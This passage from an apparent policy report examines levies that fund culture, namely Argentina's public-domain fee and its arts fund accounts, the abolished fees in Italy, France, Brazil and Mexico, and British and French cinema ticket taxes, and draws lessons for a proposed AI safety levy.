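| Immersive art exhibition | 3% of ticket sales | SAVA (visual artists' society) |

Argentina charges 3% of the product's price for the use of a public-domain painting on a label or package. School textbooks are exempt, as are free cultural or educational events without advertising. The same rules apply to works by foreign and Argentine authors.

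The unfair-competition argument fits some of these rates much better than others. At the theatre rate, a theatre saves nothing by choosing an old play, as the argument requires. But a 1% charge on a printed book is probably far too small to offset the advantage of not paying an author.

A radio station pays a fee equal to 10% of its bill for copyrighted music, whether it plays public-domain music all day or hardly ever. The fee works like a surcharge on the station's music licence, so it is easy to calculate because SADAIC already knows how much each station owes. As a result, much of the income comes from the use of modern music.

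### From the user to the fund

Private collecting societies, which already gathered copyright payments for authors or performers and shared them out, do most of the collecting. After staging a public-domain play, a theatre sends one of these societies, Argentores, a sworn statement of how many tickets it sold and at what price, and pays by the end of the following month. Argentores also handles copyrighted plays, so the theatre deals with the same office either way.

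The societies pass the money to the fund every month by cheque or bank transfer. They earn a commission, the size of which Marzetti calls "undisclosed". Publishers pay the fund directly before a book goes on sale and include a certificate from the printer stating the number of copies.

The fund's staff then match each payment against the societies' statements. They also search newspapers and websites for performances of old plays and check whether Argentores has collected the fee. When a station seems to be behind on its payments, they check with SADAIC and open a case if the debt is above a legal minimum. Late payers owe interest and an adjustment for inflation.

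According to the fund's auditors, the fee brought in 74.6 million pesos in the first half of 2018, or about $2.5 million at the exchange rate at the end of June. SADAIC collected 56.8 million of this, roughly three quarters. Television and satellite channels paid 45 million for music, and radio stations paid another 3.4 million. Theatres paid about 9.5 million through the two main societies, and book publishing brought in 2.8 million. SAVA, the visual artists' society, passed on 30,626 pesos, about $1,000.

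About two thirds of the money came from music on radio and television, so the fund depends heavily on broadcasters, whose audiences can move to online services. To limit the resulting loss of revenue, its 2022 rules cover platforms, websites and streaming services, and the Fondo Nacional de las Artes (2023) reported agreements with the telecommunications regulator and with customs, which would share information about imported works. Receipts also tend to rise with prices because most of the rates are percentages, which is useful in a country with high inflation. A levy that charged each AI developer a fixed sum would not have this advantage.

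A board decides how to spend the money. The 1958 decree provided for a president with banking experience and fourteen other members. The government appoints twelve of them from people with a record in the arts, for four-year terms that expire in two batches. The other two are a culture official and a representative of the central bank. The board divides the loan money among the arts each year, and it can also pay for scholarships, exhibitions, competitions and grants to museums and libraries.

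The board's staggered terms, which normally make it harder for a new government to replace all the members at once, didn't protect it from the military dictatorship. An *interventor*, an administrator the government appoints to replace the usual management, signed the 1977 resolution that contains the present rulebook.

### The fund's accounts, 2005 to 2015

Marzetti's study aimed to measure how much of the fee reached artists. It began with a request for information, followed by a legal case involving the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, an Argentine civil-rights organisation. The case was an *amparo*, a fast-track action to protect a constitutional right, in a federal administrative court in Buenos Aires.

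The fund answered three of Marzetti's sixteen requests in full, six in part and seven not at all. It supplied its price list and a list of people who hadn't paid, but not its accounting statements, its staff numbers and salaries, the names of grant and loan recipients, or the criteria for choosing them. It gave only a partial answer about how it monitors and pays the collecting societies. After what Marzetti describes as protracted litigation, the study had annual accounts for 2005 to 2015.

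The table gives the main figures in millions of pesos. "Paid to artists" is the accounting line for transfers to the private sector, which Marzetti uses to measure support for artists and authors.

| Year | Total income | Income from the fee | Operating costs | Paid to artists | Operating costs as share of income | Artists' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 36% | 18% |
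| 2006 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 41% | 21% |
| 2007 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 42% | 24% |
| 2008 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 55% | 20% |
| 2009 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 62% | 23% |
| 2010 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 64% | 18% |
| 2011 | 22.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 58% | 13% |
| 2012 | 25.0 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 4.4 | 63% | 18% |
| 2013 | 36.9 | 23.4 | 19.8 | 4.8 | 54% | 13% |
| 2014 | 57.0 | 40.0 | 27.8 | 5.1 | 49% | 9% |
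| 2015 | 75.5 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 7.8 | 50% | 10% |

In 2005 the fund spent almost the same amount on salaries as on artists, about 1.3 million pesos each. In 2015 it spent 24.9 million on salaries and 7.8 million on artists. Its income had grown tenfold, mostly because of inflation, and its spending on salaries had grown nearly twice as much.

According to Marzetti's summary of the accounts, administration took between 60% and 86% of revenue and artists received between 10% and 23%. The range for artists matches the table to within a point. The range for administration seems to be a mistake, because it matches the fund's total spending, which includes the money for artists. In 2009, for example, the fund spent 87% of its income, but more than a quarter of that spending went to artists. Operating costs alone were between 36% and 64% of income. This is still very high for a body whose main job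 is to give money away, and in each of the eleven years the fund spent more on operations than on artists.

The fund may have done somewhat better than the table suggests, for two reasons. Some operating costs may have paid for things artists used, such as exhibitions the fund organised itself. Loans are also probably missing from the artists' column, because lenders normally record a loan as money owed to them, not as spending. The fund's founders meant it to work partly as a bank for artists, and in 2014 and 2015 it spent only about 60% of its income, so much of the rest could have been lent. Nobody outside the fund can tell without the list of loans that Marzetti asked for. If the fund kept the money instead, inflation would have quickly reduced its value.

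Marzetti was a critic of the fee before seeing these accounts, and had called the fund "a black hole" in *Two Key Laws For The Public Domain Fare Differently In Argentine Congress* (2012). But the figures come from the fund itself, and the strongest evidence in them, the growth of the payroll, doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the other costs.

The rules did little to prevent any of this. The 1958 decree requires the board to send the government a monthly statement and an annual balance sheet, and to prepare an annual report. It doesn't seem to limit the share of income that the fund can spend on its own running costs, or to require it to publish a list of grants. A law creating an AI safety levy could easily do both. A cap on overheads would need careful drafting, though, because an evaluator's salaries and computers are part of the work being funded, not a cost of distributing money.

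### Why the fee has lasted

Marzetti's explanation comes from public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes officials and organised groups pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. Most payers lose too little to make a campaign against the fee worthwhile. Those who don't pay are unlikely to be caught, because the fund can't afford to police every bar, website and small publisher. It actively monitors only prominent cultural institutions, most of which belong to the state. The fund's staff depend on the fee for their salaries and the collecting societies earn commission on it, so both would resist abolition.

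The collecting societies probably also like the fee because their members' works compete with those in the public domain. When an old play costs as much as a new one, the new one becomes a little more attractive.

The 2018 audit supports the claim about weak enforcement. In six months, court action against debtors brought in 4,036 pesos, about $135. The fund opened 22 cases in that period, and those the auditors sampled included two unpaid debts of about 16 million pesos each for the performance of music. Together these came to more than 40% of what the fee raised in the half-year. Tax secrecy prevents the auditors from naming the debtors.

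The claim that the burden falls mainly on public institutions looks weaker. It may be true of the fund's inspections, since inspectors can easily see from a state opera house's advertised programme that it is performing Verdi. But most of the money comes from broadcasters, and most Argentine broadcasters are private companies. They pay because SADAIC bills them for music anyway. A levy added to a bill that companies already have to pay needs much less policing than one that relies on self-reporting.

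The fund defends itself mainly by saying that it runs the system properly. The auditors found nothing to criticise and judged the controls on collection acceptable, but they were the fund's internal auditors and examined how the money came in, not how much of it reached artists. So their report and Marzetti's figures could both be right.

Artists have a small part in Marzetti's explanation because they receive so little of the money. But a grant of a few thousand pesos matters more to its recipient than the fee does to a television channel, and artists can attract public attention, which a payroll department can't. When a government tried to close the fund, artists were its most visible defenders.

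### The attempt to close the fund

On 27 December 2023, less than three weeks after President Javier Milei took office, the government sent Congress a 664-article bill to cut back the state. The bill would have closed the fund, among other bodies (El Cronista, *Ley ómnibus de Milei*), and the state would have reassigned the fund's staff, budget and property (La Voz, *Ley ómnibus de Javier Milei*). The bill would also have abolished the fee, though *Eliminación del dominio público pagante* (De Loredo, Antola and colleagues, 2024) describes this as incidental to the closure.

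Artists' groups across the country protested, and the government gave way. Its revised proposal, according to the newspaper Hoy Día, kept the fund but promised to modernise it and to stop administrative spending from becoming an excessive burden. The concern about administrative spending was close to Marzetti's main complaint, but Marzetti recommended abolishing the fee and, if the government wanted to keep the fund, paying for it in some other way.

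De Loredo and three other deputies then proposed almost exactly that, in a bill whose one working article would have repealed article 6(c) of the 1958 decree. The fund would have remained but lost its main source of income, which the bill didn't replace.

To show that the fee does harm, the deputies cited research on what happens when copyright ends. Sigmund Freud's works entered the public domain in Italy in 2010, and within nine months ten publishers had brought out 36 of them, compared with 16 publications in the eleven years from 1999 to 2009. A study of 64,000 books on the British market found that public-domain titles were at least 5% to 15% cheaper than copyrighted ones. But both findings compare copyright with a free public domain, so they are weak evidence about one where publishers pay 1% of the retail price and need nobody's permission. The increase in Freud publications might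 well have been nearly as large with such a fee. The evidence would be more relevant to theatres and concert halls, which pay the full copyright rate.

The fund still exists, and the fee still appears to be law. Presidencia de la Nación's *Anexo IV*, an annex on the fund's internal organisation, places the fund in the Secretariat of Culture, under the President's office, and still cites Decree-Law 1224 as the basis for its grants and loans. Neither the bill to close the fund nor the one to repeal the fee seems to have succeeded.

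The national film institute, which the 2023 bill also targeted, has fared worse. A labour reform law published on 6 March 2026 ends the institute's earmarked income from 1 January 2028, according to the explanatory notes to a bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress. After that, the institute will depend entirely on annual funding from Congress.

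## Public-domain fees that were abolished: Italy, France, Brazil and Mexico

Argentina's fee has survived every attempt to end it, but four other countries gave up similar charges between 1976 and 1996. Brazil's repeal was the only one that followed a loud public argument. A publisher's newspaper article set off a campaign against the fee, and the authorities stopped collecting it within a year of setting the rates. France seems to have dropped its fee when it found taxes that raised more. The reasons for repeal in Italy and Mexico are unclear.

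| Country | Dates | Charge | Recipient | End of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1925 to 1996 | 5% on performances, 3% or 2% on books | The state and writers' welfare funds | Law 159 of 1993 (books), Decree-Law 669 of 1996 (the rest) |
| France | 1956 to about 1976 | A royalty, as if copyright had continued | Caisse nationale des lettres | Replaced by two taxes |
| Brazil | 1973 to 1983, with rates set only in 1976 | 5% on books and tickets, 4.2% on records | A state copyright fund | Law 7.123 of 1983 |
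| Mexico | 1963 to 1993 | Apparently 2% of takings | Education ministry | Apparently the copyright reform of 1993 |

According to Chaves, a Brazilian law professor who defends the fee in *Domínio Público no Brasil*, the publisher Pierre-Jules Hetzel proposed a 5% charge on old works to a congress in Brussels in 1858. For much of the twentieth century, international bodies favoured such fees. A League of Nations committee recommended the idea in 1927, and in 1952 the UNESCO conference that adopted the Universal Copyright Convention asked governments to study it.

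In 1949 a UNESCO bulletin surveyed existing public-domain fees and found that countries meant different things by the term. Most often an authors' society collected the money and spent it on culture or on writers in need, though the state sometimes took a share. Bulgaria charged for only twenty years after copyright expired and split the income between the Treasury and the authors' union. Romania took 5% of the price of a book and 25% of a theatre's takings.

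By 2010 WIPO was more concerned with protecting the public domain than with charging for it. *Scoping Study on Copyright and Related Rights and the Public Domain* (Dusollier, 2010), which WIPO commissioned, discusses the fee alongside other potential limits on the free use of old works, such as technical locks on digital copies.

### Old works against new ones

Latin America had the most determined supporters of the argument that free old works compete unfairly with new ones. Delia Lipszyc, an Argentine copyright scholar, argued that publishers can also threaten to publish free works instead when a living author asks for too much money. Carlos Mouchet, another Argentine jurist, thought that if every work cost something, publishers and theatres would choose works by quality. He wanted the fee to apply to foreign classics too, since publishers would otherwise print those and neglect Argentine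 authors.

Supporters of the fees denied that the public domain gave readers cheap classics. Guilherme Figueiredo, who led Brazil's writers' association in the 1940s, said any bookseller's catalogue would show that old books rarely cost less than new ones. Mouchet said the same about theatre tickets, and noted that publishers often put classics into expensive luxury editions. On this view, publishers keep the saving, so a fee would take money from them rather than from readers.

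Chaves quotes no figures from either of them, and the British study that Argentine deputies cited in 2024 suggests the opposite, since it found that public-domain books were cheaper. Mouchet's reasoning also has a flaw. Mouchet wrote that publishers never complain when paper or labour becomes more expensive because they add the increase to the price, but they would presumably do the same with the fee, and readers would pay it.

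The argument about what publishers choose to print seems stronger than the one about prices, since a publisher can prefer a royalty-free text even if readers never see a discount. But the effect was probably small for books. Someone who wants a new novel about life in São Paulo won't accept Homer as a substitute, and a royalty is only one of the costs of a book. The effect was probably larger in theatres and concert halls, where a manager chooses between old and new works for the same evening and audience.

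Critics also objected to paying living writers for the work of dead ones. The Italian jurist Tullio Ascarelli, criticising an early Brazilian bill, asked what right the members of a writers' association had to be paid for the works of Hemingway or Thomas Mann just because such an author might die without heirs. Pedro Vergara argued that the state may look after something that belongs to everybody but may not hand it to one group. Both objections are much stronger against a fee that goes to a writers' association than against one that goes to a public arts fund.

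The French lawyer Robert Plaisant saw value in the fee but described it as close to a tax, and said it put users at a disadvantage compared with those in countries without it. Mouchet more or less accepted that it was a tax. He argued that the state was using its ordinary power to charge for an economic activity on its territory, such as publishing a book, rather than inheriting Shakespeare's rights. This explains how Argentina could charge for *Hamlet* without owning it, but leaves the fee open to the objection that governments shouldn't tax culture.

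Opponents could also say that the fees raised little and cost a lot to collect. Collection costs for the four abolished fees don't seem to be available, so the best evidence is still what Marzetti wrote about the high running costs of Argentina's fund. There are a few figures for how much Italy's fee raised.

### Italy

Some of the confusion over Italy's dates comes from an older rule. The copyright law of 1882 let anyone reprint a work during the later part of its protection by paying the copyright owner 5% of the price, an arrangement lawyers call a legal licence. This was not a public-domain fee, because the work was still under copyright. The public-domain fee dates from 1925, according to Chaves, and the copyright law of 1941 revised it.

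The charge on books was 3% or 2% under the 1941 law. In practice the publishers' association paid a lump sum under a contract, so no one had to count copies. All of that money went to welfare funds for writers. The charge on performances and broadcasts belonged to the state, which passed on only part of it to the welfare funds. The authors' society SIAE had the power to collect charges on the state's behalf and presumably collected this one.

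Performances and broadcasts brought in 1 million lire in 1941 and 39 million in 1948, but Italian prices rose by something like the same factor over those years, so the real income probably changed little. At the exchange rate of the time, 39 million lire was about $70,000, a tiny sum for a country of more than 45 million people. The publishers' contract added 5 million lire in 1948 and 5.5 million in 1949.

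The fee reached Italy's Constitutional Court in 1970 through the case of Diamante Russo, who ran a bar and faced a criminal charge for playing recorded music there without a permit from SIAE. The judge in that case objected that article 175 of the 1941 law left the amount of the public-domain fee to a royal decree, whereas the Italian constitution requires any compulsory payment to rest on a law. In *Sentenza 58/1970* (Corte costituzionale, 1970), the court replied that article 175 covered only public-domain works and so was irrelevant to Russo's case. It added that Parliament had in any case fixed the rate at 5% in a law of 1942, which left no room for discretion. Without that law, the objection would have been much harder to answer, so a levy that leaves its rate to an agency, as New York's does, would be more exposed in a country with a rule like Italy's.

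Certifico's *Legge 22 aprile 1941 n. 633* (2025), an updated text of the law, shows that Italy ended the fee in two steps. Law 159 of 22 May 1993 repealed articles 177 to 179, on books. Decree-Law 669 of 31 December 1996 repealed the remaining two articles, and Parliament confirmed the decree in February 1997. The available record does not show why Italy ended the fee. It was probably raising very little by 1996, since the decree was part of the budget measures for the following year and a government looking for money would be unlikely to give up a valuable source of it, but this is a guess from the timing.

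Italy still charges for some uses of old art under a separate law, the cultural heritage code of 2004. Museums and other public bodies can demand a fee from anyone who reproduces an object in their collections for profit. The fee depends on who holds the object, not on whether its copyright has expired. A publisher can print Dante without paying anyone, but a company that puts Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man* on a jigsaw puzzle may owe money to the Venice gallery that holds the drawing. In 2022 a Venice court sided with the gallery against the puzzle maker Ravensburger.

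### France

France created its fee to rescue a fund that was short of money. The Caisse nationale des lettres (national fund for literature), set up in 1946, supported French writers and helped publishers issue literary works that might not otherwise appear. Its main income was a 0.2% tax on publishers' sales. According to *50 ans de soutien au développement du livre et de la lecture*, a history of the French culture ministry's book policy, this tax had so many exemptions that it didn't raise enough for the fund to do its work.

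A law of 25 February 1956 therefore extended the term of copyright for the fund's benefit. When the rights of an author's heirs expired, the fund took their place, and publishers and theatres presumably went on paying much as before. The ministry's history gives 1957 as the starting year, probably because the implementing decree came only at the end of November 1956. The Société des Gens de Lettres, a writers' society, collected the money. The fund spent it on grants, encouraging new writers, and pensions for writers who were old or could no longer work.

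French legislators thus did what Mouchet said the state should not do, and made a public body the heir of dead authors. A practical advantage was that the fund could claim a royalty through an organisation that already handled royalties, much as Argentina's fund relies on the composers' society to bill radio stations. But the income depended on which books were selling and only partly made up for the shortfall, according to *50 ans de soutien au développement du livre et de la lecture*. The amount raised is not known.

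The fund changed its name to the Centre national des lettres in 1973, the year a long boom in French publishing ended. A working group under Paul Granet then recommended giving it more money. From 1976 it received the 0.2% tax on a somewhat wider base and a new 3% tax on copying equipment, which was a first response to publishers' complaints that photocopying was reducing their sales. The two taxes finally gave the centre substantial resources, and it expanded from helping writers to also supporting translations, book promotion and purchases by libraries.

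Most accounts place the end of the public-domain fee in 1976. The ministry's account of that year's reform describes the new taxes without mentioning the fee, and no official reason for dropping it is on record. The most likely explanation is that the fee was no longer needed. The tax on photocopiers had a fast-growing base, could be collected from a small number of importers and manufacturers, and did not require anyone to work out whether a given book was in copyright. Its yield rose 15% above inflation between 1982 and 1990.

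But the new income may not all have been extra. The government restored its own grant to the centre in the early 1980s, so it must have withdrawn or suspended that grant earlier. It may have done so because the centre was now receiving the taxes, but the dates aren't clear enough to be sure. France abolished both taxes from 2019, and the centre, now called the Centre national du livre, depends on the culture ministry's budget.

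Some French writers and publishers still wanted the old fee back. In 2009 three authors reminded the culture minister in an open letter that Édouard Herriot had proposed a fund for living authors in 1927, funded by a tax on works entering the public domain. *Contribution du domaine public à l'économie éditoriale* (2009), a study by Le MOTif, a book-industry observatory in the Paris region, quotes a similar proposal for a charge of perhaps 1%. The centre and the professional associations would have managed the money jointly. The proposal does not seem to have led to anything.

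### Brazil

Brazil's fee took almost thirty years to become law, then collapsed in less than a year. Guilherme Figueiredo and Clóvis Ramalhete drafted a bill for the writers' association in the 1940s, and a congress of writers debated it in 1947, but it never reached a vote. The idea returned in a draft copyright code that Chaves helped write in the 1960s, and the government put a stronger version into its own copyright law, Law 5.988 of 14 December 1973.

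Chaves's draft would have charged a publisher a third of a normal author's royalty. Article 93 of the law set the fee at half, or a tenth for teaching materials, and extended it from publishing to every profitable use. It also required anyone using a public-domain work to get permission from the National Copyright Council (CNDA), a state body. The law omitted the draft's statement that permission would not be exclusive, so it was unclear whether the first publisher to get permission for *Don Quixote* could stop others from printing it.

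The council set the rates on 17 August 1976. Publishers owed 5% of the retail price of a book, and theatres and concert halls owed 5% of their ticket sales. Record companies owed 4.2% of the price of a record, or less if only some of the music on it was old. The rates for teaching uses were a fifth of these. Publishers had to open their accounts to the council's inspectors, and the money was to go to a state copyright fund. Because 5% was meant to be half of a normal royalty, works by dead authors would still have been cheaper to publish than works by living ones, and the fee would have removed only half of the unfair advantage it was supposed to correct.

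On 11 March 1977 Carlos Lacerda, a well-known politician and journalist who had become a book publisher, attacked article 93 in the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*. He called the payment simply a tax, and asked whether Brazil or Germany should collect for a performance of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. He objected that anyone who wanted to publish the Bible or the *Kama Sutra* would have to ask a ministry for permission and hand over 5%. Figueiredo replied that the idea could hardly surprise Lacerda, because he had belonged to the writers' association when it proposed the fee and had attended the 1947 congress that discussed it.

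Six days after the article, the congressional record published Senator Luiz Viana's bill to repeal article 93. In a short justification, Viana called article 93 a mistake and reproduced Lacerda's text. About two months later, the Senate's justice committee approved the bill unanimously. Its rapporteur, Senator Wilson Gonçalves, argued that the fee contradicted the civil code and amounted to expropriation without compensation, and asked who would be paid for the works of Homer or Dante. By 20 July the council had decided to stop charging the fee, and newspapers described the mood among Rio's publishers as almost festive.

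Congress took another six years to repeal article 93, which it did with Law 7.123 of 12 September 1983. No figures for what the fee raised seem to exist, but the council collected it for eleven months at most, so it can't have raised much.

The recorded reason for abolishing the fee, that Congress had made a mistake, is not very convincing. A lawyer for the council pointed out in April 1983 that legislators had been considering the idea since 1946, that leaders of every party had supported the first bill, and that an expert committee had examined the fee before it became law. Congress may well have passed article 93 without reading it closely, as Lacerda said, but its drafters included the fee deliberately.

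Chaves argues instead that Congress gave in to pressure groups. Publishers campaigned for repeal through their trade associations, and repeal let broadcasters and other large media companies go back to using old works for free. Chaves also blames some associations of copyright owners, and "inspectors" who took advantage of the confusion to collect fees that nobody owed on old works. Argentina's collecting societies, by contrast, have a reason to defend the fee.

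Chaves was hardly a neutral witness. He helped draft the law and, according to the byline of his *Domínio público em matéria de Direito de Autor* (1980), was vice-president of the council that collected the fee. But the sequence of events fits the explanation well. A publisher wrote the article, a senator copied it into a bill within a week, and publishers celebrated the result. Lacerda's arguments could still be right, because people who pay a fee can lobby for a repeal that is also a good idea.

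Specialists in copyright law objected instead to the requirement to get permission, which Lipszyc thought could lead to covert censorship. The danger was real in Brazil, where a military government was already censoring books and plays. On 10 June 1977, in the middle of the campaign, an inter-American copyright conference in São Paulo passed resolutions that recommended public-domain fees but opposed requiring official permission. Chaves later suggested replacing permission with a notice to the council. That might have satisfied the lawyers, but it wouldn't have satisfied the publishers, who also objected to the 5% fee.

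Brazil's fee was also politically vulnerable. Book publishers faced a rate of 5%, compared with 1% in Argentina, and they were a small, articulate group with easy access to newspapers. The fund had existed too briefly for anyone to depend on it, whereas Argentina's had 65 years to gain defenders before a government tried to close it.

### Mexico

Mexico's fee is the least documented of the four. Chaves dates it to 1963 but does not describe how it worked. The rate appears to have been 2% of the income from using a public-domain work, payable to the education ministry. How much the fee raised is unknown.

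Mexico seems to have abolished its fee in a December 1993 reform of its copyright law, which also lengthened copyright from 50 to 75 years after the author's death. It was then changing much of its intellectual property law to prepare for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect on 1 January 1994. The agreement dealt with protecting works in copyright and didn't forbid a charge on works in the public domain. Legislators may have dropped the fee as part of a general tidying-up of the law, or because it raised too little to be worth keeping, but the available record does not show which.

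## Levies on cinema tickets in Britain and France

From 1950 to 1985 British cinemas handed over a small part of the price of each ticket to help pay for British films. French cinemas have done much the same since 1948. Both countries lost a large part of their cinema audience to television, which shrank the base of both levies. Britain kept the charge on tickets alone until the government abolished it. France extended the charge to television, then to video, and eventually to streaming. The evidence that this extension saved the French levy is mixed.

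### The Eady Levy

Harold Wilson, then the minister for trade, proposed the British levy in 1949. The state had just begun lending to film producers through the National Film Finance Corporation, but a loan was little help to a producer whose films couldn't earn back their cost. Direct state payments to producers would have counted as a subsidy under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and American film companies would have objected, so the levy avoided the problem by transferring money from cinemas to producers.

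Sir Wilfred Eady, a Treasury official, designed the scheme, which started in September 1950 as a voluntary agreement within the industry. Cinema operators paid one farthing (1/960 of a pound) for every seat they sold at more than threepence, according to an appendix to *The Film Industry in Canada* (1977). A farthing on each of the 1.4 billion tickets that British cinemas sold in 1950 would have come to about £1.45 million.

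The exhibitors agreed partly because the Treasury changed the entertainments tax on cinema tickets, which they disliked, at the same time, and because they kept half of the pooled money, which worked as a rebate on that tax. The other half went to the makers of British films.

Parliament made the levy compulsory in 1957. By then cinemas were losing customers to television, and a voluntary scheme, like the proposed AI Assessment Fund, depends on its least willing members. Under the Act, the levy was supposed to raise £3.75 million in its first year and £2 million to £5 million a year after that.

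Customs and Excise now collected the levy, and a separate new public body, the British Film Fund Agency, distributed the money. According to the BFI's *Film policy in the UK 2000-2010* (2015), some went to the National Film Finance Corporation and the Children's Film Foundation, and the rest went to the producers of qualifying British films. The arrangement looked settled in April 1981, when legislators gathered its scattered rules into a single statute, the UK Parliament's *Film Levy Finance Act 1981*, but they abolished it four years later.

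### Paying producers by box office

The Agency had few decisions to make about producers because a formula set each British film's share of the fund in proportion to its takings at British cinemas. The producer did not have to spend the money on another film.

As an invented example, suppose the fund has £4 million to give out in a year when British films take £40 million at the box office, so a producer gets 10p from the levy for every pound a film takes. Two films each cost £300,000 to make, and their producers receive a fifth of box office takings.

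| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Box-office takings | £2,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Producer's fifth | £400,000 | £20,000 |
| Result without the levy | £100,000 profit | £280,000 loss |
| Levy payment | £200,000 | £10,000 |
| Result with the levy | £300,000 profit | £270,000 loss |

The levy triples the profit on the film that was already making money and barely changes the loss on the other. If its purpose was to help films that couldn't cover their costs, it was a very poor method.

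The formula also had advantages. Nobody at the Agency could favour a friend or reject a film because of its politics, and a newcomer with a hit was paid at the same rate as an established company. Investors might also back more British scripts, since a successful British film would earn a levy payment on top of its share of the ticket money. But the payment came too late to help finance a first film unless a bank or distributor would lend against it.

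A producer's payment also depended on how much other films took. If a third film, C, takes £10 million, total takings rise to £50 million and the payment per pound falls to 8p. Film C receives £800,000, a fifth of the fund. Film A's payment falls to £160,000 and Film B's to £8,000, although their ticket sales have not changed.

### The American share

To count as British, a film had to be made by a British company, and most of its labour costs had to go to British workers. The rules did not restrict where the money came from, so an American studio could set up a British subsidiary, hire a British crew and claim from the levy fund. United Artists, for example, financed the early James Bond films, which a London company made at Pinewood Studios.

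The film historian Fenwick argues that the levy intensified "runaway production", the movement of Hollywood film-making to cheaper places abroad, and that American productions took most of the money. Estimates of their share in the mid-1960s run as high as 80%. In 1964 the trade paper Variety reported that only one film was in production in British studios, financed by a major American company. Variety presented this as ironic because people had praised the British fund as "the envy of most other European nations".

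How bad this was depends on what the levy was for. American productions gave work to British technicians and to studios that might otherwise have closed. They did much less for British production companies, which were supposed to become able to finance their own films. Low British costs also attracted American productions, so the levy was only partly responsible for these effects. The American studios could easily leave, and around 1970, after heavy losses, they cut their British spending sharply.

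The American companies did not need to cheat or lobby, because they met the published conditions better than anyone else. A formula protects a fund from biased officials, but not from an overly loose definition of who qualifies.

### Falling admissions and abolition

British cinemas sold 96% fewer tickets in 1984 than in 1950. The right-hand column of the table shows what the original farthing levy would have raised if it had applied to every ticket.

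| Year | Cinema admissions in Britain | Yield of a farthing a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,396 million | £1.45 million |
| 1960 | 501 million | £520,000 |
| 1970 | 193 million | £200,000 |
| 1980 | 101 million | £110,000 |
| 1984 | 54 million | £56,000 |

The actual levy raised much more than this because ministers kept changing the rate and ticket prices rose. By 1977 the rate was one ninth of the part of the ticket price above an exempt amount, according to *The Film Industry in Canada*. The BFI gives it as one twelfth of the whole price. Terra Media, a reference site on media history, lists six amendments to the collection rules between 1970 and 1978.

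By the early 1980s, Britain's levy raised only a few million pounds a year, roughly what Parliament had expected in 1957, although prices had risen more than sevenfold. To match the value of the £3.75 million planned for its first year, it would have needed to raise about £28 million in 1984.

The government explained the abolition in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, in July 1984. It considered the levy an unreasonable burden on cinemas and an inefficient way to encourage film-making. Both complaints had some merit. Cinemas were closing all over the country, and a twelfth of the ticket price is a lot for a business with falling sales. The 1950 bargain also no longer gave exhibitors anything in return, since Parliament had abolished the entertainments tax in 1960 and there was no tax left to rebate.

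But the first complaint was an equally good reason to charge other businesses. By 1984 far more people watched films on television and video than in cinemas, yet neither broadcasters nor video companies paid into the fund. Producers' groups wanted the levy to cover both. Ministers refused, which Hill (2012) attributes to the Thatcher government's general determination to remove restrictions on free trade. The government also ended the quota requiring cinemas to show some British films, and privatised the National Film Finance Corporation.

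The Films Act, which became law on 23 May 1985, abolished the levy and the Agency. It also ended the collection of detailed statistics on British cinemas, which Terra Media's *Films Act 1985* calls regrettable. Admissions had already reached their lowest point. They recovered to 72 million in 1985 and kept growing as companies opened multiplexes, so the levy might have had a larger base had it lasted a few more years.

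Public money for British films returned in the 1990s, when John Major's government gave them a share of the new National Lottery's revenue. Hill attributes this partly to growing criticism that the government had neglected film. In 2025 a parliamentary committee urged ministers to consider a levy on streaming companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *Tariffs, tax reliefs and a streamer levy*. Ministers had refused a similar extension of the cinema levy forty years earlier.

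### The French ticket tax

French cinemas pay 10.72% of the price of every ticket, which is higher than the British rate of one twelfth. The money goes to the Centre national du cinéma et de l'image animée (CNC), a public body under the culture ministry. The CNC gets no money from the general budget, and nearly all its income comes from earmarked taxes. It made only about €20 million from other sources in 2025, according to the finance committee of the French Senate.

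The CNC has much more power than the British Film Fund Agency had. It promotes French film-making, supports the industry, distributes the tax money and helps to write the laws that govern the industry. It therefore advises the government on taxes that it has an obvious interest in keeping.

Its support takes two forms. Automatic support depends on past success, as in Britain. A producer earns a credit with the CNC based on the film's audience, and distributors and exhibitors earn credits of their own. But the producer has to invest the money in a new French production within a set period, which ranges from three to ten years depending on the kind of recipient. If Film A were French, its producer would still receive much more than Film B's, but the money would have to go into the next film.

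The CNC awards selective support to individual projects after consulting commissions of professionals. The main film commissions typically include directors, producers, screenwriters and distributors. The best-known scheme is the *avance sur recettes*, a loan that the producer repays out of the film's takings. Most films don't earn enough to repay much of it, so it works largely as a grant. Film B, which has no record of success, would have a chance of support here that it did not have under the Eady formula.

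By the Sénat committee's figures, automatic support was about €437 million in 2025, or 55% of the CNC's €795 million in support spending. Selective support was €285 million, or 36%, and the committee lists the rest under other headings. For cinema film production alone, automatic support was €80.5 million and selective support was €53.5 million. The automatic share of all support spending was 62% in 2019, so the commissions have become somewhat more important since then.

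People who know the film industry are probably the best judges of a script, but they also compete with the applicants, work with them, and may apply themselves the next year. An AI safety fund would have this problem more severely because its field is so small. The automatic scheme is a partial safeguard, since a producer whom the commissions dislike can still earn support by attracting audiences.

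French cinemas charge the ticket tax on American films as they do on French ones, but almost none of that money goes back to American films. Only approved productions earn support, and a company under American control does not qualify as a producer. In 2004 a Paris court cancelled the approval of *A Very Long Engagement*, a French-language film by a French director with a mostly French cast, because it judged that the production company was a front for Warner Bros. The British rules would probably have allowed the same arrangement.

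### From tickets to streaming

France began taxing television channels to fund film and programme production in the mid-1980s, around the time Britain abolished the Eady Levy. *Mission d'information flash sur les taxes sur les services vidéo*, which the deputy Masséglia presented to the National Assembly in July 2026, gives a good account of the later taxes on video. Parliament added a 2% tax on the sale and rental of video cassettes in 1993. In 2004 it extended this to films that people pay to watch online, because renting a cassette was taxed and renting the same film online was not. It extended the tax to foreign sellers in 2013, when they had about a quarter of the market, and to advertising on free video platforms such as YouTube in 2016.

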